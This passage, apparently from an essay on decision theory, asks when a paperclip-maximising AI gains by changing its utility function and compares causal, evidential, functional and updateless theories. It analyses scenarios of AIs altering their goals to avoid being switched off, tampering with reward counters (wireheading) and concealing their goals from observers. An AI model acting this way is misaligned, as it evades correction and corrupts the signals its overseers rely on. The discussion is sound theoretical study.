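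A larger prize can make up for a fixed amount of damage, but the changed agent may melt the prize itself if that is the nearest supply of metal. Suppose it melts half of whatever Omega makes. Changing then yields only aR/2, and the scan has to be more than about 73% accurate for the change to be worthwhile. If the changed agent melts nine-tenths of the prize, changing only breaks even with a perfect scan, because the 1,000 paperclips left are as many as the agent would have made by itself. If the changed agent would melt the whole prize, the present agent should refuse the offer no matter how many paperclips Omega promises.

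### Coming to want both

The agent could also change only part of its goal, so that it wants both paperclips and staples. Miller and colleagues tell a story in which an AI adopts its programmers' wishes as half of its goal, then later realises that everyone else still has reason to fear it. It then divides its goal equally among paperclips, its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. The AI had expected its programmers to switch it off if it kept its original goal, so V was close to zero, and devoting even a modest share of its future efforts to paperclips would produce many more of them.

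The weight an agent gives to paperclips doesn't determine the share of its wire that it uses for them. Suppose that the agent's utility is 0.6 for each paperclip plus 0.4 for each staple, and that both take the same wire and time to make. It would use all of its wire for paperclips, not just 60%, because any piece of wire is worth more to it as a paperclip. For the same reason, it would not melt the prize. If Omega counted this agent as wanting staples, the agent would lose nothing by changing to this goal, and it would gain from the change with any scan that was better than chance.

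Omega might instead give paperclips in proportion to the weight the agent puts on staples. Suppose the scan is perfect and the prize for a complete change is 10,000. The agent could put just under half the weight on staples, go on making its 1,000 paperclips and receive nearly 5,000 more, for a total of nearly 6,000. A complete change would give it 10,000, but a complete change beats this near-half change only if R is more than twice V. If R were only 800, a complete change would leave the agent with 200 fewer paperclips than no change, while a weight of just under half on staples would leave it with nearly 1,400. An agent may have reason to give up part of its goal for a prize too small to justify giving up all of it.

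If an agent values each extra staple less the more staples it has, and the same is true of paperclips, it would make some of each. Suppose that giving the two equal weight leads it to make 500 paperclips, and that Omega gives it the full prize for this. The agent then gives up 500 paperclips instead of 1,000, so the break-even accuracy falls to 52.5%.

Miller and colleagues also describe an alliance in which a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both adopt a goal split evenly between paperclips and thumbtacks so that they can trust each other. Each expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted than if neither had changed. Part of the paperclip maximiser's reward is that the other agent starts to value paperclips, which offsets some of the weight it stops giving them itself. Omega offers it no such change in another agent's goal, so the prize has to make up for the whole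 loss.

### Three conditions for a change of goal

Miller and colleagues set out three conditions that they think account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

- The AI expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
- It cares about how other agents will interact with it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

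In a report the journal published alongside *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, a referee found it unclear how the conditions fit together. Miller and colleagues then explained that the expected gain is probably necessary and sufficient by itself. The other two conditions matter because an AI is unlikely to gain from changing its goal unless other agents can affect the things it wants and can see that its goal has changed.

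In the staples offer, the accuracy of the scan measures how well Omega can observe the agent's goal. At 50%, the scan is no better than a coin toss, so the agent would gain nothing by changing its goal and would lose its own 1,000 paperclips. At 52%, Omega can partly observe the goal, and the agent cares whether Omega makes 10,000 paperclips, but the agent still expects 5,800 if it keeps its goal and 5,200 if it changes. So the agent can still do worse by changing its goal even when Omega can partly observe that goal and the agent cares what Omega does.

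An AI can care how others act because they can affect the things it wants, even if it doesn't wish them well or want their approval. Miller and colleagues think an AI that rapidly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably leave its utility function alone, for much the same reason that an agent with a large V should refuse Omega. The other agents can also be hostile. In one of their examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it visibly changes its utility function to make green paperclips extremely bad for it. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which leaves more paperclips in the world, as it originally wanted.

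The gain can also depend on how many others have made the same change. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will both get nothing. Suppose that ordinary agents split the money evenly with each other and give in to an agent that insists on $80. Acquiring the new preference then earns an agent more money on average only if fewer than 60% of its potential opponents already have it.

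Omega can scan the agent, but in other cases an AI may have to make its goals visible itself. It might show others its code. AIs that wanted to keep the rest of their programming private could let a program examine their code and reveal only their utility functions. Miller and colleagues expect that an AI's actions would reveal something about its goals anyway, unless it was willing to act against its own interests to hide them.

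A second referee objected that an AI's current utility function may be a poor guide to what it will do next, because the AI could change the function again before it acts. This is a serious problem for a partner who wants to know whether the AI will keep a promise. It matters less to Omega, which wants the agent to love staples at noon and needs the scan to be accurate only at that moment.

### Why not adopt the behaviour and keep the goal?

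The second referee also thought it was close to a contradiction to require that the change be a gain by the old utility function, and Miller and colleagues took up the point in the paper. Suppose π is the best behaviour by the old utility function U, and π′ is the best behaviour by the new function U′. If the agent does better by U when it changes to U′, then π′ must score higher than π by U. But π was supposed to score highest by U. If π′ is better, the agent could apparently adopt π′ and keep U.

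Miller and colleagues answer that in some situations π′ includes the act of changing U. They illustrate this with a villain who has a "neuroscanner" that reads utility functions, and who will destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its own. The reasoning is the same when the scanner's owner offers a reward. Suppose that Omega's scan is 99% accurate:

| What the agent does | Expected paperclips |
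|---|---|
| Keeps its goal and makes paperclips | 1,100 |
| Keeps its goal and makes staples, as a changed agent would | 100 |
| Changes its goal and makes staples | 9,900 |

An agent that copied the changed agent's outward behaviour but kept its own goal would do worst of all, because it would make no paperclips and the scan would almost certainly reveal that it still wanted them. Neither reading of "behaviour" leads to a contradiction. If the word covers only what the agent does in its factory, π′ is not better than π by the standard of U. If it also covers what the agent does to itself, π′ can be better, but then π was not the best behaviour available.

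An agent that wants paperclips would do best to change its goal, pass the scan and then make paperclips as before, for an expected total of 10,900. But once it really wanted staples, it would not do this. The agent can use its old goal to decide whether to make the change, but it will then act on the new one. It therefore has to judge the change together with everything the change will lead to, as a realistic agent does in the model of Everitt and colleagues.

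The referee accepted the neuroscanner case but doubted that one could generalise from it. For behaviour-conditional offers, this doubt is often justified. If Omega paid the agent to make staples, the agent could make them for the sake of paperclips and keep its goal. The referee similarly asked why the AI should make its programmers' aims part of its ultimate goal when it could promote them as a means to making paperclips. Changing its goal lets the AI follow a course of action that it would otherwise abandon once it was out of danger.

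This defence works only if an AI cannot commit itself to the whole course of action while keeping its old goal. The referee who had asked about the three conditions pointed out that an AI using UDT might follow through without modifying itself. If so, other AIs might prefer to switch to UDT and keep their goals. Miller and colleagues left the matter out of their paper. Their answer is therefore strongest for offers like Omega's, in which the reward depends on the AI's goal. Where others care only about what the AI will do, it may be able to satisfy them without changing its goal.

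### Why wireheading is different

Tampering with its own measure of success can look like another change of goal that would benefit an agent. AI researchers call this wireheading, after rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains that refused food and sex to keep pressing a button. Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If the robot's utility function is to maximise the number in the register, it can increase the number directly without playing chess, but it gains nothing by changing the register if its utility function is to win games.

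Suppose the paperclip maximiser keeps a count of its paperclips. Changing the count to 10,000 would not produce any paperclips, so the agent's present goal gives it no reason to do so. It does have a reason to keep the count accurate, because it needs to know which of its methods work. Omohundro therefore expects almost all systems to protect the way they measure utility as well as the utility function. Omega's prize, unlike a false count, consists of actual paperclips.

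Miller and colleagues think that if an AI tampers with its counter, we were wrong about its final goal, and that goal hasn't changed. On their view, the AI wanted a high count all along and made paperclips only to raise it, until it found an easier way.

They also use the word "wireheading" for an AI that picks a new utility function because it is easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues call this hedonistic self-modification, and use "wireheading" only for interference with the evidence or reward that an agent receives from its environment. They imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and wants to maximise the reward it receives for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the highest value. A realistic agent would not use the command, because afterwards it would no longer care about its moves and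 would win fewer games. But Everitt and colleagues point out that their proof does not rule out tampering with the chess program. The agent might alter the program to send high rewards when it was losing, without changing its utility function.

An agent can therefore refuse every change of goal and still tamper with its measure of success. Omega would have little to offer such an agent. If the paperclip maker had only ever wanted a high number in its counter, it could set the counter to 10,000 itself and would not need to start valuing staples.

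## What causal and evidential decision theory advise

Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about the staples offer when Omega scans the agent after it has chosen, but they can disagree when Omega makes its prediction first.

### The date of the prediction

The two theories put different probabilities into the expected-utility sum. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the difference for a choice between two acts when the world may be in either of two states, S₁ and S₂. An EDT agent uses the probability of each state given that it performs the act A:

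evidential value of A = P(S₁ | A) × U(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A, S₂)

A CDT agent uses the same probabilities for every act:

causal value of A = P(S₁) × U(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × U(A, S₂)

The states in the causal formula are things the agent's act can't affect, including facts about what each act would cause. When Omega scans the agent at noon, after the choice, one such state is that the scan would read the agent correctly. In that state, the agent causes the prize to exist if it changes its goal, but not if it keeps its goal. Both formulas therefore give the same results as before. If the scan is 99% accurate, they give 9,900 paperclips for changing and 1,100 for keeping. The break-even accuracy is 55%.

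Now suppose that Omega predicted yesterday what the agent would want at noon today. If Omega predicted that the agent would want staples, it made 10,000 paperclips and locked them in a warehouse. Otherwise it left the warehouse empty. The agent can't see inside, and it must decide this morning whether to change its goal.

Let p be the agent's probability that the warehouse is full. Changing its goal is worth 10,000p paperclips by the causal formula, and keeping it is worth 1,000 + 10,000p. Keeping is better by 1,000 whatever p is, so a CDT agent keeps its goal. It expects to find the warehouse empty, since it expects to keep its goal and Omega is nearly always right. But it doesn't think changing would fill the warehouse.

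An EDT agent uses the probability of the prize given each choice, which is 99% if it changes its goal and 1% if it keeps it. It again expects 9,900 paperclips if it changes and 1,100 if it doesn't, so it changes. More generally, it changes whenever the prize is more than 10 percentage points likelier given a change than given no change, because a 10% chance of the prize is worth the 1,000 paperclips it gives up.

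A CDT agent would act differently if it had heard of the offer two days ago, before Omega made the prediction. Its actions could then still affect the prediction, so it would compare 9,900 for changing its goal with 1,100 for keeping it, and prefer to change. Resolving to change later wouldn't be enough. By this morning the prediction would be in the past and keeping its goal would again be better by 1,000, so the agent would drop its resolution, and Omega would have foreseen this. The agent would have to change its goal at once or bind itself to change later, for example by setting a timer it couldn't stop that would change its goal just before noon.

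Two-boxers can accept this advice, just as they can endorse preparing for Newcomb's problem before the prediction. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, thinks of binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. An agent that has already come to want staples doesn't need to be bound in this way, because it doesn't want to change back.

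In the last version, the warehouse has a glass wall. An EDT agent can see whether the prize is there, so its choice gives it no further evidence about that. If the prize is there, the agent will have 11,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10,000 if it changes it. If the floor is empty, it will have 1,000 if it keeps its goal and none if it changes it. It therefore keeps its goal in both cases, as a CDT agent does. Omega will usually have foreseen this, so most such agents see an empty floor.

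| When Omega examines the agent | CDT | EDT | Expected paperclips at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the choice | Change | Change | 9,900 for both |
| Before the choice, with the result hidden | Keep | Change | 1,100 under CDT, 9,900 under EDT |
| Before noon today, but after the agent hears of the offer | Change or bind itself at once | Change, now or later | 9,900 for both |
| Before the choice, with the result visible | Keep | Keep | 1,100 for both |

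An EDT agent would give up as many as 8,800 paperclips to cover the glass wall before looking through it, because it would then change its goal and expect 9,900 paperclips instead of 1,100. A CDT agent would give up none, since covering the glass doesn't change what is behind it.

An agent that hasn't heard of any offer has a weaker reason to prepare for one. Schwarz describes a demon who tries to work out what people would do in Newcomb's problem and gives a million to those who would take both boxes. People who have turned themselves into one-boxers would miss out on this million. Likewise, some rival of Omega might reward paperclip maximisers that would have refused to want staples. Unless the agent has some idea which being it is more likely to meet, it can't tell whether being ready to change its goal would help or harm it.

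A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people face something like Newcomb's problem whenever others decide whether to trust them, and that vengeful demons are rare. This supports a habit of keeping promises more than it supports a readiness to change one's final goals, because people deciding whether to trust someone mostly want to know what she will do.

### What an agent already knows about itself

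An EDT agent changes its goal in the hidden-warehouse case because choosing to do so would be favorable evidence about what Omega foresaw. If the agent knows itself well, it may already have that evidence before choosing.

In the smoking example, suppose that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving for cigarettes. Someone who notices the craving gets no further evidence about the lesion from smoking, so EDT no longer advises her to give up. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence of EDT. In Huttegger's illustration, a player feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Given the tickle, the chance of the million is the same whether she takes one box or two, so EDT advises her to take both.

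Most players of Newcomb's problem feel no such tickle. Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. Whatever lets the predictor forecast a rational agent's act must influence the act through what the agent believes and wants. Once the agent knows what it believes and wants, the act gives no further evidence about the prediction. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's conclusion that EDT "will deliver correct prescriptions" if the decision maker monitors her deliberation properly. By correct prescriptions he meant the ones that CDT gives.

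Suppose that Omega based yesterday's prediction on how the agent values paperclips and how it weighs up offers. The agent examines the same facts and concludes that the warehouse is 70% likely to be full, whatever it now does. It therefore expects 7,000 paperclips if it changes its goal and 8,000 if it keeps it, so an EDT agent keeps its goal. It would do the same if its choice were slight evidence about whether the warehouse is full, provided that this evidence shifted the probability by less than 10 percentage points.

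How much news is left depends on how much more Omega knows about the agent than the agent knows about itself. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, makes this precise with a predictor that has all the player's data and perhaps more. The predictor works out the probability that the player will take one box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. She should take both boxes if she thinks the predictor knows no more than she does, and one box if she thinks it knows nearly everything about how she will decide.

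Suppose the agent in the staples offer thinks it is 50% likely to change its goal. It believes that Omega, using extra data, put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and filled the warehouse with that probability. If the agent changes its goal, the higher figure becomes more likely, and the chance of the prize is 52%. If it keeps its goal, the chance is 48%. Changing is therefore worth an expected 5,200 paperclips and keeping 5,800, so the agent keeps its goal. If Omega's figure is instead either 90% or 10%, the chances of the prize are 82% and 18%. Changing is then worth 8,200 paperclips and keeping 2,800, so the agent changes its goal.

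So the 99% in the original example must be Omega's success rate with agents that know themselves as well as this one does. A long record of success with less reflective agents wouldn't be enough to establish that rate.

The agent can also learn about itself while it deliberates. Leaning towards staples is some evidence that Omega foresaw a change. That evidence alters how much each choice seems to be worth, which may change the agent's leaning. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, thought that by the end of this process an agent's beliefs and desires would already take into account everything its act could reveal. Brian Skyrms then showed that, on Jeffrey's and Eells's assumptions, deliberation doesn't reliably bring EDT into line with CDT. Huttegger drops one of those assumptions and finds plausible models in which it does. In those models, the two theories conflict only when an agent expects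 not to be fully effective as an agent.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* points out that a person who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing from her choice, but that she may fail to do what she has chosen. Agents that modify themselves might well expect such failures. Suppose that the paperclip maximiser decides to keep its goal but makes a mistake while editing its code and ends up wanting staples. If Omega foresees mistakes as well as decisions, what the agent ends up wanting is still evidence about the warehouse, even if the agent knows what it decided.

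Some philosophers reach the same advice by a shorter argument. Schwarz reports that, on their view, an agent that is deliberating should not treat its possible acts as evidence about the past. If they are right, EDT recommends taking both boxes, and also keeping the goal if Omega made its prediction yesterday.

### Choices that still look best once made

An EDT agent would also keep its goal if it considered only ratifiable choices. A choice is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility assuming the agent has chosen it. To apply the test, we separate the agent's decision from the act that carries it out. The agent treats its decision as evidence about Omega, then asks whether carrying it out would still be best.

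If the agent has decided to want staples, the warehouse is 99% likely to be full. It can then expect 9,900 paperclips if it goes ahead and 10,900 if it backs out, so the decision isn't ratifiable. If it has decided to keep its goal, the warehouse is only 1% likely to be full. Keeping the goal is then worth an expected 1,100 paperclips and switching to staples 100, so this decision is ratifiable. When Omega scans the agent after the choice, the ratifiability test favours changing the goal instead, because an agent that backed out would fail the scan.

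These calculations assume that Omega foresaw the decision but would not have foreseen the agent backing out. If Omega also foresees changes of mind, an agent that decides on staples and then backs out will probably find the warehouse empty. The test then loses its force for much the same reason that the tickle defence did when Omega could foresee mistakes.

An agent deciding whether a change of goal is ratifiable has to judge the change by its present goal, before making it. If it could use the new goal instead, almost any change would count as ratifiable, even one that Omega had offered nothing for.

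Sometimes no straightforward choice is ratifiable. Suppose an agent wants paperclips, and Omega has put 10,000 of them in one of two vaults. One vault opens only for agents that want staples and the other only for agents that want paperclips, and Omega has chosen the one it expects the agent won't be able to open. If the agent decides to keep its goal, the paperclips are probably in the staples vault, so changing looks better. If it decides to change, they are probably in the paperclips vault, so keeping looks better.

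The agent might choose at random. Suppose that Omega can foresee the odds the agent will use but not the result. If the agent changes its goal with probability 45%, each option is worth 5,500 paperclips, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. This only works if Omega can't foresee the result. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* describes a game in which a predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it thinks the player won't open. If she has an even chance of opening each door, and the predictor is right 80% of the time about which one she ends up opening, she can expect only $20, compared with $50 if the predictor couldn't foresee the result.

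### What a learning program settles on

Ratifiability also matters for programs that learn by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that estimate the reward from each action and learn to take the action with the highest estimate. They placed these programs in environments where rewards depend partly on the program's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each action. In their everyday example, other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car more often once they know that it rarely takes risks, so the car is worse off for being known as cautious as well as for each cautious act.

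In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 if it is full. The predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to x, the program's own probability of taking only that box. The expected rewards are:

- one box: 10x
- both boxes: 5 + 10x
- the policy as a whole: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

Always taking one box is the best policy, yielding an average of 10. But at every value of x, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. The program's estimates come to reflect this, so if its policy settles, it settles on always taking both boxes, for an average of 5.

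Bell and colleagues prove that if a program ends up taking the actions it rates highest, and its estimates are accurate whenever its policy settles, then any policy it settles on must be strongly ratifiable. This means that every action the policy uses has the highest expected reward given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always to take both boxes. The estimates stay accurate if the program keeps trying every action. A program that stops taking both boxes may take one box forever, because it no longer collects the evidence that two boxes would pay more.

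Bell and colleagues use Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, to show that some programs never settle on a policy. In the problem, a man must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find the man. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A program that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't follow that policy, so if it keeps exploring, its policy keeps changing.

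We can apply the result to the staples offer by treating a change of goal as an action. A program plays many rounds, always receives its reward in paperclips, and starts each round with its original goal. Omega fills the warehouse with a probability equal to the program's probability of changing its goal. Always changing would earn 10,000 paperclips a round. But for any given probability of changing, keeping the goal earns 1,000 more than changing it, so a program that meets the conditions and settles on a policy will always keep its goal and earn 1,000 a round.

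This is a prediction about what such programs will do, and Bell and colleagues note that philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires ratifiable choices. The prediction also depends on what the predictor forecasts. If the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the program can't randomise unpredictably, then taking one box pays more on average, and an ordinary learner will learn this. Other researchers have shown that programs that estimate the value of whole policies tend to learn the policy that EDT recommends.

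### "Why ain'cha rich?"

When Omega has already made its prediction and hidden the result, EDT agents end up with an average of 9,900 paperclips and CDT agents with 1,100. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers about this kind of gap by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) restates a version of this argument by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that because everyone can see that one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing, CDT commits an agent to an option that foreseeably does worse. They conclude that the rational choice is to take one box.

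Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, an argument which comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose "there were no millions to be had". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody would think the irrational choice caused the reward.

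The complaint about rewarding irrationality doesn't fit the staples offer very well, because Omega rewards agents that will want staples, however they come to want them. If a burst of radiation were going to change the agent's goal at eleven o'clock, and Omega foresaw it, the warehouse would be full even though the agent had made no irrational choice. But a CDT agent can still make Lewis's other point, that it never had a choice about whether the prize would exist.

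Lewis then conceded that the reply wouldn't move his opponents. He had hoped to show that supporters of any theory must admit that a predictor can reward irrationality. To test this, he imagined a predictor that promises a million dollars to whoever it expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. Such a predictor is impossible. If EDT condemned taking one box, the million would go to people who take one box, so EDT would recommend taking one. If EDT condemned taking both, the million would go to people who take both, so EDT would recommend taking both. If EDT rated the two choices equally, nobody would get the million, so EDT would recommend taking both for the extra $1,000.

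An evidentialist who knows the terms of an offer can therefore deny that it will reward choices she considers irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff, because both sides can consistently disagree about whether the one-boxers' wealth proves a lot, as one-boxers say, or nothing, as two-boxers say.

Another of Gibbard and Harper's arguments uses transparent boxes. Gallow retells it in a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Both once played a version with two transparent boxes and found the box for the million empty. Their friend Fred found it full, took only that box and left $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred made a mistake, yet he went home richer than she did, so Chloe says Erica can't treat wealth as a sign of rationality. Erica replies, with an argument Gallow credits to Ahmed, that people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence,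 probabilities and desires. She considers the comparison with Fred unfair because he could see a million dollars and she could not. She says that she and Chloe did face the same choice when the contents of the million-dollar box were hidden, and that she did better.

Chloe thinks this comparison is unfair too, because over many games Erica has more money available to her. If the two women found the million equally often, Chloe would always end up $1,000 ahead. Gallow's Chloe concludes that rational people create more wealth in the long run, but don't necessarily have more.

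The dispute over which comparison is fair repeats the original disagreement. Everyone can accept that a fair comparison holds fixed whatever the agents' choices make no difference to. A causal theorist therefore holds the warehouse's contents fixed, and the agent that keeps its goal then does better by 1,000 paperclips. An evidential theorist doesn't hold the contents fixed, because the choice is evidence about them, and the agent that changes its goal then does better by 8,800. Someone who hasn't chosen between the theories can't use the paperclip totals to decide.

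Weatherson argues that evidentialists shouldn't use the argument at all, because their own theory sometimes does predictably worse. In his example, a player sees the result of a coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon that hasn't seen the coin hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. It has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would say after each result. If the word tells it nothing, or surprises it, it guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

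| Coin | Player says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible player says "Up". After tails, an EDT player reasons that if she says "Down", the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she says "Up", the demon will have foreseen that she says "Up" whichever way the coin lands and will guess at random, which gives her an expected 34. So she says "Down". Her answer then always reveals how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

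Weatherson compares her with someone who follows Gallow's version of CDT. He stresses that there are now many causal theories, which agree about Newcomb's problem but differ on cases like this one. After tails, a follower of Gallow's theory adds up what each word would bring under the demon's two possible predictions. "Up" would bring 34 if the demon had predicted "Up" and 40 if it had predicted "Down", while "Down" would bring 22 and 44. The totals are 74 and 66, so this player says "Up" after tails as well as heads. The demon learns nothing and guesses at random, and this player averages 127.

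Ian Wells earlier described a two-stage game in which EDT does worse than every version of CDT. Ahmed objected that Wells's players aren't in equivalent situations, since each begins with different beliefs about what she will do later. Weatherson thinks this objection would also undermine the original argument, because one-boxers and two-boxers have different beliefs about what is in front of them. The objection also doesn't apply to Weatherson's own game, where the players differ only after tails and have the same beliefs at that point.

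He doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better than EDT. If the 400 payoff were lowered to less than 60, the EDT player would have the higher average, although neither player considers that payoff when deciding what to say after tails. He thinks the argument from riches is about which theory an agent would have been best off adopting at the start, whereas under both EDT and CDT an agent chooses by what can still happen. He says his example doesn't count against using the argument to defend theories that reject this way of choosing, though he has other objections to those theories.

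## What functional and updateless decision theory advise

CDT and EDT agents consider only outcomes that can still happen. Under functional and updateless decision theory (FDT and UDT), an agent may also give weight to outcomes that it knows did not happen. This makes it more willing than a CDT agent, and sometimes more willing than an EDT agent, to change its goal after Omega has made its prediction.

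### How FDT evaluates a choice

An FDT agent regards its way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. To compare changing its goal with keeping it, the agent takes four steps:

1. It imagines that the function returns "change".
2. It works out what else would then be different, anywhere that something computes the same function or responds to the result.
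3. It holds everything else fixed and calculates the expected utility.
4. It repeats these steps for "keep", then does whichever came out higher.

With f for the function, the formula that corresponds to those for EDT and CDT is:

functional value of A = P(S₁ if f returns A) × U(A, S₁) + P(S₂ if f returns A) × U(A, S₂)

The second step, which is the unusual one, traces a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They explain it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If that sum had a different answer, both displays would change. But if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink. When a predictor has modelled an FDT agent, the agent treats the prediction like the second calculator's answer, whereas it treats a mere correlation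 like the second calculator's colour.

In the staples offer with the hidden warehouse, Omega made its prediction yesterday. Suppose it ran the agent's decision procedure on this choice, with 99% accuracy. If the procedure returns "change", Omega's model almost certainly returned "change" too, and the agent can expect 9,900 paperclips. If it returns "keep", the agent can expect 1,100. An FDT agent therefore changes its goal.

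Now suppose that Omega never modelled the agent. It had noticed that machines from a certain factory usually end up wanting staples, so it filled the warehouse for any agent with a serial number from that factory. The serial number doesn't depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns, so an FDT agent reasons as a CDT agent does and keeps its goal. This leaves it 1,000 paperclips better off whether the warehouse is full or empty.

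| How Omega made yesterday's prediction | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It modelled this choice | Keep | Change | Change |
| It read a trait that goes along with the choice | Keep | Change, unless the agent already knows whether it has the trait | Keep |

An agent may not know which method Omega used. Changing gains it 8,800 paperclips if Omega modelled the choice and loses it 1,000 if Omega read the serial number. The agent should therefore change if it thinks the chance that Omega modelled the choice is more than about 10%.

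Yudkowsky argues that even a CDT agent can distinguish a prediction based on a model of its choice from one based on a trait, if it considers the difference early enough. It would bind itself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but it would see no point in binding itself to give up a harmless habit that is only a symptom of a disease. Likewise, it would bind itself in advance to change its goal if Omega was going to model its choice, but not if Omega was going to look up its serial number.

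The trait could also be a goal. In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion gives people a utility function on which smoking is worth $1,000, while for everyone else it is worth slightly less than nothing. The agent doesn't know which utility function it has. Its decision doesn't change the probability p that it has the lesion, so it smokes, gaining p × $1,000 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares accept Ellery Eells's complaint that an agent so ignorant of its own desires is unrealistic, and recommend that philosophers drop the example. But the example shows how FDT would handle an Omega that paid only agents whose original goal was staples. A paperclip maximiser could not become such an agent by changing today, so FDT would advise it not to try.

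### When the agent can see the prize

FDT differs from EDT if the warehouse has a glass wall. Suppose Omega filled the warehouse only if it foresaw that the agent would change its goal on seeing the prize. The agent looks in and sees 10,000 paperclips. CDT and EDT agents would keep their goal and end up with 11,000.

When an FDT agent sees the full warehouse, it chooses its procedure's output for that observation, but it still counts the possibility of an empty warehouse in its calculation. If the output is "change", there is a 99% chance that Omega provided the prize of 10,000 paperclips and a 1% chance that the agent finds the warehouse empty and makes 1,000 itself, for an expected total of 9,910. If the output is "keep", there is a 1% chance of 11,000 paperclips and a 99% chance of 1,000, for an expected total of 1,100. So the agent changes its goal, even though it can already see the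 paperclips and they will stay there whatever it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure as the hitchhiker's choice once he is safely home. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay the driver but that a player who sees the million should take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told. Some people who don't support FDT also think the player should leave the visible $1,000. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class were evidentialists, and that many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both were transparent.

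### Updateless decision theory and the coin toss

The standard introduction to UDT is a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

Paying now brings the agent nothing. It knows that the coin landed heads, and the $10,000 belonged to a result that didn't happen. CDT and EDT agents refuse. A UDT agent asks which policy looked best before the toss. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying was worth:

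0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The agent pays because it follows the policy that had the highest expected value when both results were still possible, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. It doesn't expect paying to change how the coin landed or to earn it a later reward.

FDT usually agrees with UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT, but they use a simpler version in which it chooses single acts, because they think the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

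### Two copies with different goals

The same reasoning can lead agents with different goals to serve each other's goals. Imagine that Omega copies a paperclip maximiser, but replaces paperclips with paperweights throughout the copy's goal and history. Omega then picks one of the two agents at random and lets it make either 1,000 of the thing it wants or 1,000,000 of the thing the other agent wants.

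Suppose Omega picks the agent that wants paperclips. By its own goal, 1,000 paperclips are better than 1,000,000 paperweights, so CDT and EDT agents take the paperclips. Before Omega picked, though, the two possible policies compared like this:

| Policy of both agents | Expected paperclips | Expected paperweights |
|---|---|---|
| Make what I want | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 |
| Make what the other wants | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |

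Each agent gets a thousand times as much of what it wants if both make what the other wants. If the two really do decide alike, a UDT agent that wants only paperclips will therefore make 1,000,000 paperweights, without either agent's goal changing.

It is less obvious that FDT supports the exchange. In their model of the smoking lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares treat decisions made with different utility functions as outputs of separate functions. When the agent imagines changing one output, it holds the other fixed. If the paperclip maximiser did the same here, it would hold the paperweight agent's choice fixed and conclude that making paperweights gained it nothing. For the exchange to work, the two choices must depend on something the agents share, such as a rule for handling such offers, though the dependence needn't be very strong. Judged from before the pick, the paperclip maximiser gives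 up an expected 500 paperclips by making paperweights. It gets them back if its choice makes it just 0.1 percentage points more likely that the other agent would have made paperclips.

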